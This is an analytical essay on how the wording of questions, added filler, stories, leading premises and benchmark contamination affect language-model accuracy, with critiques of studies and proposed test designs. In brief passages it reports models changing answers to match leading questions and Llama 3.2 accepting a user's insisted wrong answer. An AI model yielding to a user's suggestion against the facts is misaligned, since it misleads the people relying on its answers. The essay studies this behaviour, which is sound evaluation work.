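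The table gives accuracy without filler and the change in percentage points when 7,500 or 30,000 tokens of filler are added. The GSM8K prompts contained all the information needed to answer, including some worked steps, while MMLU also requires the model to recall knowledge.

| Model and filler | GSM8K | 7,500 | 30,000 | MMLU | 7,500 | 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, blocked | 86.1% | −3.3 | −19.6 | 62.8% | −15.9 | −21.1 |
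| Mistral-7B, blocked | 64.5% | −4.8 | −15.1 | 53.8% | −7.5 | −11.8 |
| GPT-4o, spaces | 87.8% | −7.0 | −7.0 | 82.4% | −2.1 | −1.0 |
| Claude 3.5, spaces | 95.3% | −3.8 | −6.0 | 82.2% | −41.7 | −67.6 |
| Gemini 2.0, spaces | 83.2% | +7.7 | +6.2 | 81.9% | −3.0 | −3.9 |

The models could usually still find the information. With 30,000 tokens of essays in the prompt, Llama could recite 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems word for word, but its accuracy on them fell by 24.2 points. The distance between the information and the question doesn't fully explain the drop either. When Du and colleagues put the two next to each other, with all the filler spaces before them, Llama's accuracy still fell by up to 20 points and Mistral's by up to 17.

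Claude's 67.6-point loss on MMLU needs a different explanation. Its score fell to 14.6%, well below the 25% it would get by guessing, so in many cases it probably didn't choose an option at all. The paper's Claude figures also look unreliable. They are identical for two unrelated tasks, and the text gives the version as 3.7 instead of 3.5.

The shortest blocked filler was 3,750 tokens, or several pages, and a user's message is rarely anywhere near that long. Filler of this length lowered the two open models' scores on GSM8K by about 2 points. On MMLU, Mistral's score fell by 4.7 points and Llama's by 11.3. A story of a few hundred tokens would presumably do less harm through length alone, but the MMLU figures suggest that length can matter for questions that need recall too.

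Shortening the prompt recovers much of the lost accuracy. Du and colleagues had Mistral first copy out the relevant information, then gave it only that copy and the question in a new prompt. When the original prompt contained 26,250 tokens of essays, this raised Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K from 35.5% to 66.7%.

### Arithmetic stories that grow

An older test, E-GSM, used real stories instead of blank filler. In *Can LLMs Solve Longer Math Word Problems Better?*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo lengthen GSM8K problems in four rounds, from an average of 77 tokens to 386, while keeping each problem's numbers and answer. The tested models reasoned step by step before answering.

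| Model | 77 tokens | 192 tokens | 302 tokens | 386 tokens | Right in all four longer versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 94.1% | 91.8% | 87.6% | 81.0% | 74.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 93.4% | 91.1% | 86.3% | 77.9% | 71.9% |
| Gemini Pro | 83.7% | 77.9% | 71.8% | 63.4% | 49.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 80.9% | 77.9% | 72.5% | 64.4% | 46.6% |

The losses from the shortest to the longest version range from 13 to 20 points. Length can't explain much of that. GPT-4o mini lost 15.5 points when its problems grew by about 300 tokens, while the larger GPT-4o lost only 7 in Du and colleagues' test with 7,500 blank spaces. The models and prompts differ, but the content of the stories seems to have caused most of the loss.

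Some of that content changed the problem. In one original, a mother buys cocoa for $4.20, laundry detergent for $9.45 and pasta for $1.35, and pays with $20, so her change is $5. In the first longer version, she picks up "a few more items" before going to the cashier. The story doesn't give the prices of those items, so the reader can no longer work out her change. Yet Xu and colleagues present this problem as an example of excellent quality.

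Their annotators judged 11 of 200 longer problems (5.5%) to be poor, but the true rate must be higher if problems like this one passed. Automatic filters then removed some bad problems, including any that three of the tested models nearly always got wrong. But if those models overlooked the extra shopping and answered $5, the filter would have kept the problem, and a model that pointed out the missing prices would be marked wrong.

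Prompting the models to list the known conditions and the goal before solving the problem helped a little. GPT-3.5's accuracy on the longest versions rose from 64.4% to 69.8%, while Claude 3 Opus gained only 1.3 points.

These figures are now mainly of historical interest because the models date from 2023 and 2024. Later models handle at least meaningless padding better. In Romanou and colleagues' tests, blank lines and stray characters lowered the scores of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 by less than 2 points. That padding contained no distracting details, though, so these results don't replace a test with well-checked stories.

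### Suggesting an answer

A message can also reveal which answer the asker expects. Kim, Bean and colleagues (September 2026) tested the effect of this in *Framing QA* with nine open models of 3.8 to 70 billion parameters. The models had to classify a text, such as a request for legal advice or a medical case, by choosing one of four options without reasoning first. They scored 55–62% with a neutral question, 70–90% when the prompt favoured the right option, and 48–62% when it favoured a wrong one.

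Those ranges combine several kinds of prompt. The simplest is a leading question, such as "Is this a consumer question?", with no added premise. The table shows five models' accuracy on leading questions.

| Model | Question names the right option | Question names a wrong option | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 87.9% | 27.5% | 60.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.4% | 34.3% | 50.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 81.6% | 47.7% | 33.9 |
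| Phi-4 14B | 70.3% | 55.0% | 15.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.3% | 61.0% | 6.3 |

Mistral 7B's answers seem to match almost any suggestion in the question, while the largest Llama's answers are mostly unaffected. In each of the three families with several sizes, the difference shrinks as the models get larger.

Kim and colleagues also tested premises that point towards a wrong option. They conclude that a premise's effect isn't weak on its own, but that it adds almost nothing when the question itself is also leading. With only the misleading premise, the nine models scored between 67% and 85%, which is higher than their scores on the neutral question. A misleading premise shouldn't improve accuracy. The design may explain the increase, because in the yes-or-no example they print, the question with the misleading premise still names the right option. If the multiple-choice versions did so too,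 the question gave away the answer, and the result doesn't show what a misleading premise does on its own.

The premises also stressed a true detail from the text, such as the asker's anger at a shop that had closed, which is less blunt than saying "I think it's Munich". Some gold answers are open to dispute. One asker wants to sue a national chain in a small claims court and doesn't know which office to name. The gold answer classifies this as a question about courts, not consumers, but a lawyer could reasonably say it is both. The question may therefore not have one correct answer, and a model that changes its answer isn't necessarily wrong.

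### When added text helps

Extra text sometimes raises accuracy. Akpinar and colleagues found that descriptions that fitted the question raised accuracy on PubMedQA from 40.2% to 47.6% for Claude Sonnet 3, from 45.0% to 48.2% for Haiku 3.5, and from 45.1% to 47.8% for DeepSeek-R1. Mentioning the field may help the models recall related knowledge, or they may be more likely to answer someone who sounds like a specialist.

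The descriptions may also have contained hints. The tested models wrote the fitting descriptions themselves, to match each question. In the Aschoff example, from a related test of expertise, one asker is a graduate student writing about research "in German universities", which narrows down the answer considerably. On the other question sets, fitting descriptions made little consistent difference. They raised Llama 3.2's accuracy on TriviaQA by 2.9 points but lowered Sonnet 3's by 2.1.

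Blank spaces raised Gemini 2.0's accuracy on GSM8K by up to 8.6 points, a gain that can't come from hints. Models also did better on two-step questions after processing the numbers 1 to 300, so the extra tokens may have allowed more computation. But GPT-4o and Claude lost accuracy with the same filler, and Gemini 2.0's 83.2% without filler is low for such easy problems. The spaces may instead have changed how it responded, for example by prompting it to write out more steps.

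A tester can easily check whether the added text hints at the answer by showing people the text and a list of possible answers, without the question, and asking them to choose. If they pick the correct answer more often than they would by chance, the text contains a hint, and the tester should rewrite it before comparing the results with those for direct questions.

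## Template-written questions and questions as people write them

Researchers wrote most of the stories, descriptions and rewordings in these experiments or had a language model write them. Very few came from people who wanted to know the answer. People make typing errors, leave things out and ask in fragments, so a model that does well on every templated wording could still do badly in everyday use. But real messages are much harder to compare, because any two differ in more than one way.

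### Four sources of wording

| Source | What it controls | What it misses | Gaps it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template | Phrasing stays the same across facts | Varied and untidy phrasing | Between kinds of facts, or between named and described subjects |
| Model-written paraphrase | The fact, and sometimes the kind of change | Typing errors, omissions, odd phrasing | Between tidy wordings of one question |
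| Human rewrite | The fact and who is writing | How people ask when nobody gives them the question | Between groups of writers, such as lawyers and lay people |
| Real user message | Almost nothing | A gold answer, and often some necessary details | Between a benchmark and actual use |

In *Systematic Assessment of Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Luo, Vu and colleagues (2023) compared template wording with GPT-3.5's wording on facts about people's births and deaths. When ChatGPT judged statements true or false, it was right on 77.0% of those it attempted with the templates and 77.4% with GPT-3.5's wording. For short answers, it scored 5.1% when it filled a blank in a template, 2.5% when GPT-3.5 wrote the sentence with the blank, and 19.6% when GPT-3.5 wrote an ordinary question. Asking a question instead of leaving a blank therefore mattered much more than whether the wording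 came from a template or from GPT-3.5. These scores exclude the questions ChatGPT declined, so they would not reflect a wording's effect if it mainly made ChatGPT decline more often.

Model-written paraphrases are cheap to produce, but Romanou and colleagues say their tidy, standardised language may make them too easy. They add that models may do better on text that a model wrote, or may simply handle paraphrase well. To find out, a tester could have people and a model reword the same questions, put both sets through the same checks and compare the scores.

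Testers can also give the paraphrasing model narrower instructions. *Say It Another Way* (Chataigner, Ma and colleagues, 2025) introduced AUGMENT, a method that makes one kind of change at a time. It changes the prepositions, substitutes synonyms, switches between active and passive voice, makes the style more formal, or rewrites the text in African American English. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the paraphrases, and automatic filters checked that each one followed the instructions, kept the meaning and sounded realistic.

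Chataigner and colleagues tested nine models with up to 12 billion parameters on parts of MMLU. Averaged over the five kinds of change, accuracy moved by at most 2.2% of its original value. But synonyms alone raised Falcon-7B-Instruct's score by 6%, and switching between active and passive voice alone lowered Gemma 3 12B's score in abstract algebra by nearly 12%. That subject has only 100 test questions, so the drop probably amounts to a few of them.

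The filters also let through many faulty active-passive paraphrases. Human annotators agreed with only 43% of those accepted, compared with 93% for formal style. When no paraphrase passed, Chataigner and colleagues kept the original sentence, which makes the measured effect smaller.

The paper describes its paraphrases as grounded in user behaviour, but the rules come from linguistic research because privacy limits access to users' messages. Its realism filter compares each paraphrase's perplexity with the original's, so it favours predictable sentences. A real query such as "kevin abstract hometown" might well fail it.

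Human rewrites can show how different people express the same facts. Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, describe an experiment with a mock online court in which lay people and trained lawyers drafted claims from the same facts. The lay people were worse at reporting the legally relevant details, and retired judges who didn't know who had written each claim rated theirs lower overall. A study of wording would have to separate claims that left out a necessary fact from claims that included it but expressed it badly.

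Real messages remove the need to guess how people write, but the way testers select them can distort a comparison. Cheng and colleagues started from questions that many users ask, chose the less common topics among them, and kept only questions that five open models all got wrong. Those five models therefore score 0% on the original wording, and rewording can only raise their scores. Other models probably share some of these weaknesses. Somebody who tidied up the questions and saw accuracy rise could mistake the effect of selection for an effect of wording.

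*What Makes a Good Query?* measured 22 features, such as negation and rare words, in each of 369,837 real queries. Queries with deeply nested clauses or missing details had a higher risk of false answers, while queries with a clear purpose had a lower risk. However, people who write nested clauses may also ask harder questions. To show that the wording caused the errors, a tester would have to simplify the clauses while still asking for the same fact.

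Real messages also combine several faults, and testing one fault at a time can underestimate their combined effect. When Romanou and colleagues applied two changes in succession to MMLU questions, some pairs of changes lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by up to about 45%, far more than either change did alone.

### Measuring how unusual a wording is

Calling a wording out of distribution becomes a measurable claim once the tester chooses a reference set. One simple measure is the share of reference wordings that are more predictable than the wording under test:

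unusualness of x = (reference wordings with lower perplexity than x) / (all reference wordings)

A score of 95% means that the wording is harder to predict than 95% of the reference set. The tester needs a different procedure for each of the three references:

- **Benchmark wording.** Replace the names in the benchmark's questions with blanks, train a small language model on half of them, and use the other half as the reference set. The blanks stop a rare name from making an ordinary phrasing look strange.
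- **Training text.** If the developer has published the training text, search it for the question's word sequences. Otherwise, use the tested model's own perplexity, and compare wordings of the same fact.
- **User traffic.** Take fact-seeking messages from a collection of real conversations, such as the public WildChat set, and treat them like the benchmark questions.

Here are invented scores for three ways of asking about Germany:

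| Wording | Against a templated benchmark | Against training text | Against user traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What is the capital of Germany?" | 5% | 10% | 35% |
| "germany capital" | 99% | 60% | 10% |
| The traveller story | 99% | 40% | 97% |

Going by these scores, a model's failure on "germany capital" affects many users. Few would be affected by a failure on the traveller story, although the story is fairly ordinary as text. Perplexity is an average over tokens, so the tester should compare the story with reference texts of about the same length.

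A tester can also compare whole sets of questions by training a program to tell test questions from user messages on the same topics, then trying it on new ones. With equal numbers of each, a program that is right about 50% of the time can't tell them apart. If it is right 95% of the time, the test wording clearly differs from what users write, though not necessarily in a way that affects the language model's accuracy.

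### Questions the model has already seen

A model may do better on a benchmark's original wording because that exact question was in its training data, a problem called contamination. In a test of recall, the training data should contain the fact but not the question paired with its gold answer. If the model has memorised that pair, rewording the question can lower its accuracy even when the new wording is ordinary.

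Contamination is a current problem. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) reports that base models reproduced complete benchmark questions and reference answers that weren't in their prompts. *Excess Separability* (2026), however, describes earlier work in which models stored test items without getting better answers from them. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reports that when test items were deliberately added to training text, larger models and more repetitions increased the benefit.

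Fang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LASTINGBENCH*, looked for memorisation in questions that come with long documents. They tried removing the documents, changing the question so that it contradicted the original, and having GPT-4o reword it with the same meaning. This table shows how accuracy changed, in percent, when five of their nine models received the reworded questions:

| Model | 2WikiMQA | HotpotQA |
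|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 83 → 50 | 64 → 57 |
| GPT-4o | 72 → 72 | 69 → 57 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 → 67 | 71 → 62 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 60 → 70 | 60 → 63 |
| Phi-4 | 63 → 80 | 57 → 62 |

Fang and colleagues attribute the drops to memorisation. But Phi-4 gained 17 points, so something else about the rewordings must have affected the scores. One possible cause is the scoring rule, which accepted only exact matches with the gold answer.

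The other two tests are also hard to interpret. Without the documents, GPT-4o answered 41% of the HotpotQA questions correctly, but it may have learned the facts in training. In a test of recall, those answers would count as ordinary successes. When the question contradicted the original, Claude 3 Haiku gave the original answer 40% of the time, which could be due to memorisation or to a failure to detect the change.

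*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) identifies contaminated questions by the gap in accuracy between the original wording and a paraphrase, assuming that a model with the necessary skill should do equally well on both. But faulty paraphrases and unfamiliar phrasing also lower accuracy, so the gap alone doesn't establish contamination.

A comparison with new questions would help. The tester writes them after the model's training has ended, in the benchmark's style, about facts that are as old and as well known as those in the benchmark. The model has then had the chance to learn the facts but can't have seen the questions. Suppose the results are as follows:

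| | First wording | Reworded | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old benchmark questions | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| New questions about old facts | 75% | 71% | 4 points |

Rewording lowers scores by 4 points even when memorisation is impossible, so that drop must come from the wording itself or from faults in the rewordings. Scores on the old questions drop by a further 6 points, which is what memorisation would produce. This comparison assumes that both sets were reworded in the same way and are about equally difficult.

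A second check is to test several rewordings, some more unusual than others. If the model has memorised the published string, accuracy should drop as soon as that string changes, even when the new wording is just as common. If unfamiliar wording is the cause, accuracy should be about the same across common wordings and fall as the wording becomes more unusual.

Training a model with and without the test questions gives more direct evidence. *Hubble* (2025) deliberately put test items, including some from PopQA, into training text. In a set of paired sentences that differ only slightly, training on one sentence didn't help the models with its partner. This suggests that models can memorise an item very narrowly. However, *LogitTrace* (2025) cites findings that contamination can still affect answers to rephrased or translated questions. A model that shows no wording gap may therefore still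 have memorised the benchmark.

*HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) has models imitate participants in well-known psychology experiments. Rewording the materials and replacing names with descriptions left performance essentially unchanged, but the models might still have recognised the experiments. The researchers therefore also tested whether a model's ability to identify an experiment predicted how well it imitated the participants, and found that it didn't. A tester could similarly ask a model which benchmark a reworded question comes from, or what the original wording was.

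Reddy M and Karmakar argue that rewording lowers accuracy most in the most contaminated subjects. But they ranked science and mathematics as the most contaminated, and accuracy on their indirect questions fell most in law and ethics.

### Benchmark questions in real conversations

In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) gave people questions from the MMLU benchmark and let them ask a chatbot for help in their own words. The 396 questions covered mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. In the main study, 650 people recruited online each answered three questions alone and nine with a chatbot, either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. Participants earned ten cents for each correct answer. The researchers also had each model answer every question 50 times without a user.

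People using GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4o alone on 57% of the questions and better on 15%. People using Llama did worse than Llama alone on 39% and better on 44%. Across all subjects, GPT-4o alone beat Llama alone by 25 points, but people using GPT-4o beat people using Llama by only 5 to 9 points. A benchmark can therefore greatly exaggerate how much a better model will help its users.

The 57% doesn't show how much worse the users did. About seven people answered each question with each model, so one mistake is enough to put the users below a model that is always right. If each user had a 10% chance of a mistake, users would do worse on about 52% of the questions the model always gets right (1 − 0.9⁷), and they could never do better because the model already scores 100%. This probably explains part of the difference between GPT-4o and Llama.

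Some of the gap between benchmark scores and users' scores also comes from the answer format. When the models had to reply with only a letter, as in many MMLU tests, their accuracy differed from the users' by 21 points on average. When they could reply freely, the average difference was 10 points.

To find out what went wrong, Chang and colleagues looked at questions that the model alone had answered correctly all 50 times but a user got wrong. GPT-4o read the conversations and classified the model's replies:

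| In conversations that ended with a wrong answer | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave the correct answer | 36% | 23% |
| The model gave no clear answer | 43% | 34% |
| The model gave a wrong answer | 21% | 43% |

Over a third of the GPT-4o users who answered wrongly had therefore received the correct answer and not used it. In 69% of these conversations, the user's first message wasn't a close copy of the benchmark question. Often the user asked a related but different question, for instance by leaving out information that a mathematics problem needed. In that case, a reply with no clear answer may be reasonable, and an answer marked wrong may be right for the question the user typed.

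Users' own wording and follow-up questions can also help a model answer correctly. Among questions that a model alone got right less than 10% of the time but a user answered correctly, GPT-4o gave the correct answer in 49% of the conversations and Llama in 43%.

*ChatBench* also gives some support to the idea that model-written wording is too easy. Chang and colleagues had GPT-4o play the user, and found that the simulated users' accuracy was much higher than real users' because they didn't make human mistakes. Further training on real conversations raised the correlation between simulated and real users' accuracy on each question (from 0.41 to 0.63 for conversations with GPT-4o). The test involved whole conversations, so it doesn't show how much of the difference came from the wording of the first message.

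### Medical questions from lay people

*Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025), a University of Oxford study, found a larger gap. The researchers gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios from a set of ten and asked them to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, from treating themselves at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use any other source, such as a search engine.

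When the models received the full scenarios, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%, no better than the control group.

GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds of its conversations. So very roughly half of the 60-point loss came before or during the model's reply, and users often described the symptoms incompletely. The rest came afterwards, when users failed to pick the right condition from the model's answers.

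Lay people may not be able to tell which replies to trust. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten lay people rated chatbots' replies to questions written the way patients write. The physicians rated some models clearly higher than others, while the lay people rated all of them about equally well. The sample was small and mostly young adults, but the result fits with both larger studies, in which users ignored correct answers.

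A tester can separate these failures by checking three things in each conversation: whether the user's message contained enough information, whether the model gave the gold answer, and whether the user adopted it. The following numbers are invented, for 1,000 conversations about questions that the model always answers correctly in the benchmark's wording:

| | Message had enough information | Something was missing |
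|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 700 | 300 |
| Model gave the correct answer | 665 | 120 |
| User submitted it | 600 | 105 |

The users got 705 questions right, so the score fell from 100% to 70.5%. Of the 295 failures, 180 followed an incomplete message and 80 happened because the user didn't adopt a correct answer. Only the remaining 35 count toward the wording gap, which is therefore 5% (35 of 700). The incomplete messages still test the model, since a good assistant would ask for the missing details, but asking for them is a different ability from recalling a fact.

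### Legal problems in ordinary language

Lou and Shin argue that legal benchmarks measure best-case performance, because lawyers have already removed the irrelevant details and put the facts in order. They tested three small OpenAI models on 100 multiple-choice questions from LEXam, a collection of law exams. Adding typing errors or sentences about beautiful scenery generally lowered accuracy, and the ranking of the models sometimes changed. With only 100 questions, small differences could easily be due to chance. Lou and Shin also put a typing error in every second, third or fourth word, far more than most people make. They removed all the line breaks from the versions with added scenery, which may have caused some of the drop in accuracy.

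*Beyond Expert Benchmarks*, a study from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, changes the language more realistically. It presents scenarios from LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks, in three versions: the original expert wording, a calm description in a lay person's words, and the same description made to sound distressed. Because the instructions and scoring stay the same, comparing the expert and calm versions shows the effect of lay language, and comparing the calm and distressed versions shows the effect of emotion.

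Of the three frontier models, the most robust did almost equally well on every version, while the least robust declined significantly from the expert version to the calm one to the distressed one. In some cases the distressed version helped, because its emphasis made an important point clearer. An average over the three models would hide most of this variation.

Lost details may also explain the steady decline. The researchers rewrote the original into a calm lay version, then rewrote that into a distressed one, so the distressed version lacks any detail lost in the first rewrite and may have lost more in the second. Making both lay versions directly from the original would avoid this, but they would then differ in more than emotion. It seems better to keep the design and have a lawyer check that every version still contains the facts needed for the gold answer.

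Replacing technical instructions with plain language doesn't always help. *LegalBench* (2023) reports that on one task about contracts, GPT-3.5 did substantially worse with plain-language instructions than with technical ones. A legal term can be the clearest way to state a question, at least for a model that has read many legal texts.

### A design that separates the causes

To find out why a model does worse on natural wording, a tester can ask about the same facts under every combination of two factors. The subject is either named or described, and the question stands alone, follows unrelated filler or forms part of a story. The filler has as many tokens as the story, so it shows the effect of length. For Germany, the six versions would be:

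| | Alone | After filler | In a story |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Named** | "What is the capital of Germany?" | A paragraph about baking bread, then the same question | Alex takes a train to the capital of Germany. Which city is that? |
| **Described** | The same question, with "the country that borders both Denmark and Austria" | The bread paragraph, then the described question | The same story, with the description instead of "Germany" |

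A full-length story would also include the flight and the old friend. The tester should use several stories for each relation, so that one odd sentence can't decide the result, and check separately that the model can identify the described subjects. Suppose the accuracies are:

| | Alone | After filler | In a story |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Named** | 84% | 82% | 80% |
| **Described** | 74% | 71% | 62% |

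A main effect is the average effect of one factor over the levels of the other. Leaving out the filler for now, describing the subject instead of naming it lowers the score by 10 points when the question stands alone (84 − 74) and by 18 points in a story (80 − 62), so its main effect is 14 points. Putting the question in a story lowers the score by 4 points with a named subject (84 − 80) and by 12 points with a described one (74 − 62), so its main effect is 8 points.

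The interaction is the difference between those separate effects:

(74 − 62) − (84 − 80) = 12 − 4 = 8 points

If the two effects simply added up, the described question in a story would score 70% (84 − 10 − 4). It actually scores 62%, so the two factors together lower the score by more than the sum of their separate effects. Neither main effect therefore describes any single case well. For example, the average drop of 8 points for stories overstates the drop for named subjects and understates it for described ones.

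An interaction can also appear only because of whether the tester measures losses in percentage points or as proportions. With a named subject, the story reduces right answers by 4 in every 84, or about 5%. The same proportional loss from 74% would leave about 70.5%, well above 62%, so the interaction in this example appears on both scales.

The filler shows how much of the story's effect is due to length. With a named subject, the story lowers accuracy by 4 points, 2 from length and 2 from content. With a described subject, it lowers accuracy by 12 points, to 62%, and length accounts for only 3 of them. The model seems to have particular difficulty working out the description while it follows the story.

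An interaction is harder to detect than a main effect of the same size because random errors affect it more. The main effect averages two differences, while the interaction subtracts one from the other. If the errors in the two differences are independent, detecting the interaction takes about four times as many facts.

The last step is to add real user messages. Few messages will ask about facts the tester has already chosen, so it's better to start with the messages. The tester collects ones that ask for a single fixed fact, sets aside those with too little information, and writes the six controlled versions for each remaining fact. Someone then labels each message by whether it names its subject and whether it includes a story.

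Suppose 70% of the messages name the subject and stand alone, 10% describe it and stand alone, 15% name it in a story, and 5% describe it in a story. If those features were all that mattered, and the facts in each group were equally hard, accuracy on the real messages would be

0.70 × 84 + 0.10 × 74 + 0.15 × 80 + 0.05 × 62 = 81.3%

If the model actually scores 77%, the two factors explain 2.7 points (84 − 81.3) of the 7-point drop from the plain questions. The other 4.3 points must come from something the controlled versions leave out, such as typing errors, missing words or a suggested answer. The tester can look for the cause by correcting one of these at a time in the real messages and asking the model again.

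## What a wording gap shows about what a model knows

When a model answers one wording of a question correctly and another wrongly, it is tempting to conclude that it has the fact but can't always retrieve it. Faghih and colleagues give the reasoning behind this conclusion, which has three steps:

1. The model answers correctly under at least one wording.
2. It would almost never do so without having the fact.
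3. The model has therefore stored the fact, and the other wordings fail to retrieve it.

On this view, any-wording accuracy measures how many facts a model has stored, and strict accuracy measures how many it can reliably produce. The weak point is the claim that a model can answer a question correctly only if it has stored the fact.

### Correct answers without the fact

Models don't guess at random, so they can guess correctly without knowing the fact. A model that hasn't learned a country's capital could name the largest city, and it would be right about Germany, France and the United Kingdom. Faghih and colleagues argue that a lucky guess is unlikely because even a model that knows the answer is a city has thousands to choose from, but that reasoning applies only to random guesses.

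Each extra wording also gives the model another chance. Suppose it has stored a share s of the facts and always produces those under some wording. For the rest, it has a chance g of guessing correctly under each of k wordings. The share of all facts that it gets right at least once purely by guessing is

(1 − s) · [1 − (1 − g)ᵏ]

If a model has stored 20% of the facts tested and has a 2% chance of guessing any other fact correctly each time it is asked, then over nine wordings it would guess correctly at least once for 13% of all the facts. Its any-wording accuracy, the share of facts it gets right in at least one wording, would be 33%, and two-fifths of the facts that seem to be stored would be guesses. If the chance of a correct guess is only 0.1%, guesses make up about 3% of them. This calculation treats the guesses as independent, so it probably overstates the problem, because a model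 often makes the same guess whatever the wording.

A model is more likely to get at least one wording right by guessing when there are few possible answers, as on multiple-choice tests. A model that picked one of the seven continents at random for each of nine wordings would have a 75% chance of naming the right one at least once.

A rewording can also give the answer away. "Which capital did a wall divide until 1989?" adds a clue that many people could use to answer correctly even if they never learned that Berlin is Germany's capital. The entailment checks that Faghih and colleagues used should reject most such additions, but a study that puts questions into stories adds text on purpose, and that text may contain clues.

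*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* uses a stricter test of storage. The researchers took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and gave each model the article's text up to the point where the answer appears, typically about 100 words. In one task the model continued the text, and in the other it answered a direct question about the fact. The model had eight attempts at each task, and the researchers counted the fact as stored if more than half of the gradable responses to either task were correct. A model with an independent 10% chance of guessing correctly on each attempt would pass one of these tasks about 0.04% of the time.

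However, a model that makes the same good guess every time would still pass, and 100 words of context make good guesses easier. The researchers tried to select facts that nobody could guess from the text, and they turned off reasoning so that the model couldn't work out the answer in steps. Another check would be to run the test on articles about events after the model's training ended, because any correct answers would have to come from the context.

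### Requiring every fair wording

On a stricter view, a model knows a fact only if it answers correctly under every fair wording. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* defines knowledge this way, but half of its questions are reversed and so have a different answer, which means the recall failures it found in leading models aren't purely a wording gap. When the models chose from a list of options, they did no worse on reversed questions than on direct ones, so they could apparently recognise answers they couldn't produce.

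The strict view works poorly for a question such as "Of which city would it be untrue to deny that it is Germany's capital?" The answer is Berlin, but many people who know Germany's capital would struggle with the question. If a model answers twenty plain wordings correctly and fails only this one, it would be odd to say that it doesn't know the capital of Germany.

What a wording gap shows about a model's knowledge depends on which wordings are fair. A tester could keep a wording only if nearly all people who can answer the plain question can also answer the reworded one. A requirement to answer every fair wording correctly would still become harder to meet as testers added wordings, so a threshold such as 95% seems more sensible.

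The tester can also check whether the model understood the question by putting the sentence "Berlin is the capital of Germany" before the confusing wording and asking again. If the model still fails, the problem is comprehension, and the failure isn't evidence about recall.

### Memorising and recalling

Researchers' distinction between having a fact and recalling it long predates the current models. Zheng, Huang and Chang (2023), in *Why Does ChatGPT Fall Short in Providing Truthful Answers?*, defined a fact as memorised if some suitable prompt makes the model produce it, and as recalled if the question itself does. They examined 46 factual errors that GPT-3.5 made on 200 HotpotQA questions, many of which require more than one fact. They asked the model for the necessary facts separately, then repeated the original question in the same conversation.

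When asked what event ended the period in which Chang Ucchin was born in Korea, GPT-3.5 replied that it needed more information. Once it had been asked for his date of birth, it correctly answered that the period ended with World War II. Zheng and colleagues classified six of the 46 errors as failures of recall and the rest as failures of memorisation.

Their definition of memorisation is hard to apply. Taken literally, it allows prompts that contain the answer, so a tester needs a rule about what the prompt may reveal. Failing to find a prompt that works also doesn't prove that none exists, so there could be more than six recall failures.

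The kind of text added to a question also affects the score. On another 500 HotpotQA questions, GPT-3.5 scored 58% with no added text. Adding the opening Wikipedia sentences about the people and things in the question raised this to 64.6%, although those sentences didn't contain the facts needed to answer it. Adding other sentences from the same articles lowered the score to 55%.

Zheng and colleagues attributed only 13% of factual errors to failed recall, whereas *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* attributes most of the failures of leading models to it. Newer models have surely stored more facts, but the two tests would probably give different results even for the same model, because the first 100 words of the source article are a much stronger cue than one preliminary question.

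### Two correct answers as an entry test

In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) study what happens when a user insists on a wrong answer, so they first need evidence that the model can give the right one. They include a question only if the model answers both the original and an independent paraphrase correctly. This standard is stricter than requiring a correct answer to one wording but looser than requiring correct answers to all of them. They tested eight models with roughly 1 to 9 billion parameters on 1,500 questions. The smallest DeepSeek model met the standard on 22 questions (1.5%), and the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 met it on 313 (20.9%).

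Admitting a question only if the model answers it correctly under both wordings reduces the effect of lucky guesses. A model with a 10% chance of guessing correctly has a 1% chance of doing so twice if the guesses are independent. But the admission rates don't measure a wording gap, because the excluded questions include those the model got wrong under both wordings as well as those it got right under only one.

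Some exclusions may also come from faults in the test. Dutta and colleagues audited 690 of the items in their main experiments and found only 457 fit for use, though not every fault would have affected the score. Their strict scoring rule also rejected some valid answers in a later stage. For example, it marked three responses wrong because they gave the accepted answers (Tyra Banks, Ulugh Beg and Venus) in a sentence.

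The main experiment shows that a model can fail to give a fact it still retains. In 46 conversations, Llama 3.2 accepted a user's wrong answer. Dutta and colleagues then asked the original question again with the same final instruction but different histories. The model answered correctly 16 times with the full conversation in the prompt, and 42 times when the history contained only the question and a neutral acknowledgement.

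Dutta and colleagues call this a difference in accessibility. They mean only that a model produces an accepted answer to a particular question, with a particular history, set-up and scoring rule. They make no claim about how the model stores facts. A wording gap alone supports this kind of limited claim.

### Testing the neighbouring facts

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, propose judging how firmly a model holds a fact by asking about related ones. If the answer is Berlin, these might include the river that runs through the city. Their score is

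score = p · (p₁ · p₂ · … · pₘ)^(1/m)

where p is how often the model answers the main question correctly, and p₁ to pₘ are the same rates for m neighbouring facts. If the model always gets the main question right and gets four neighbours right 100%, 100%, 90% and 10% of the time, the score is 0.55. The ordinary average for those neighbours is 75%, so the formula penalises one weak neighbour heavily. A neighbour that the model never gets right would reduce the score to zero.

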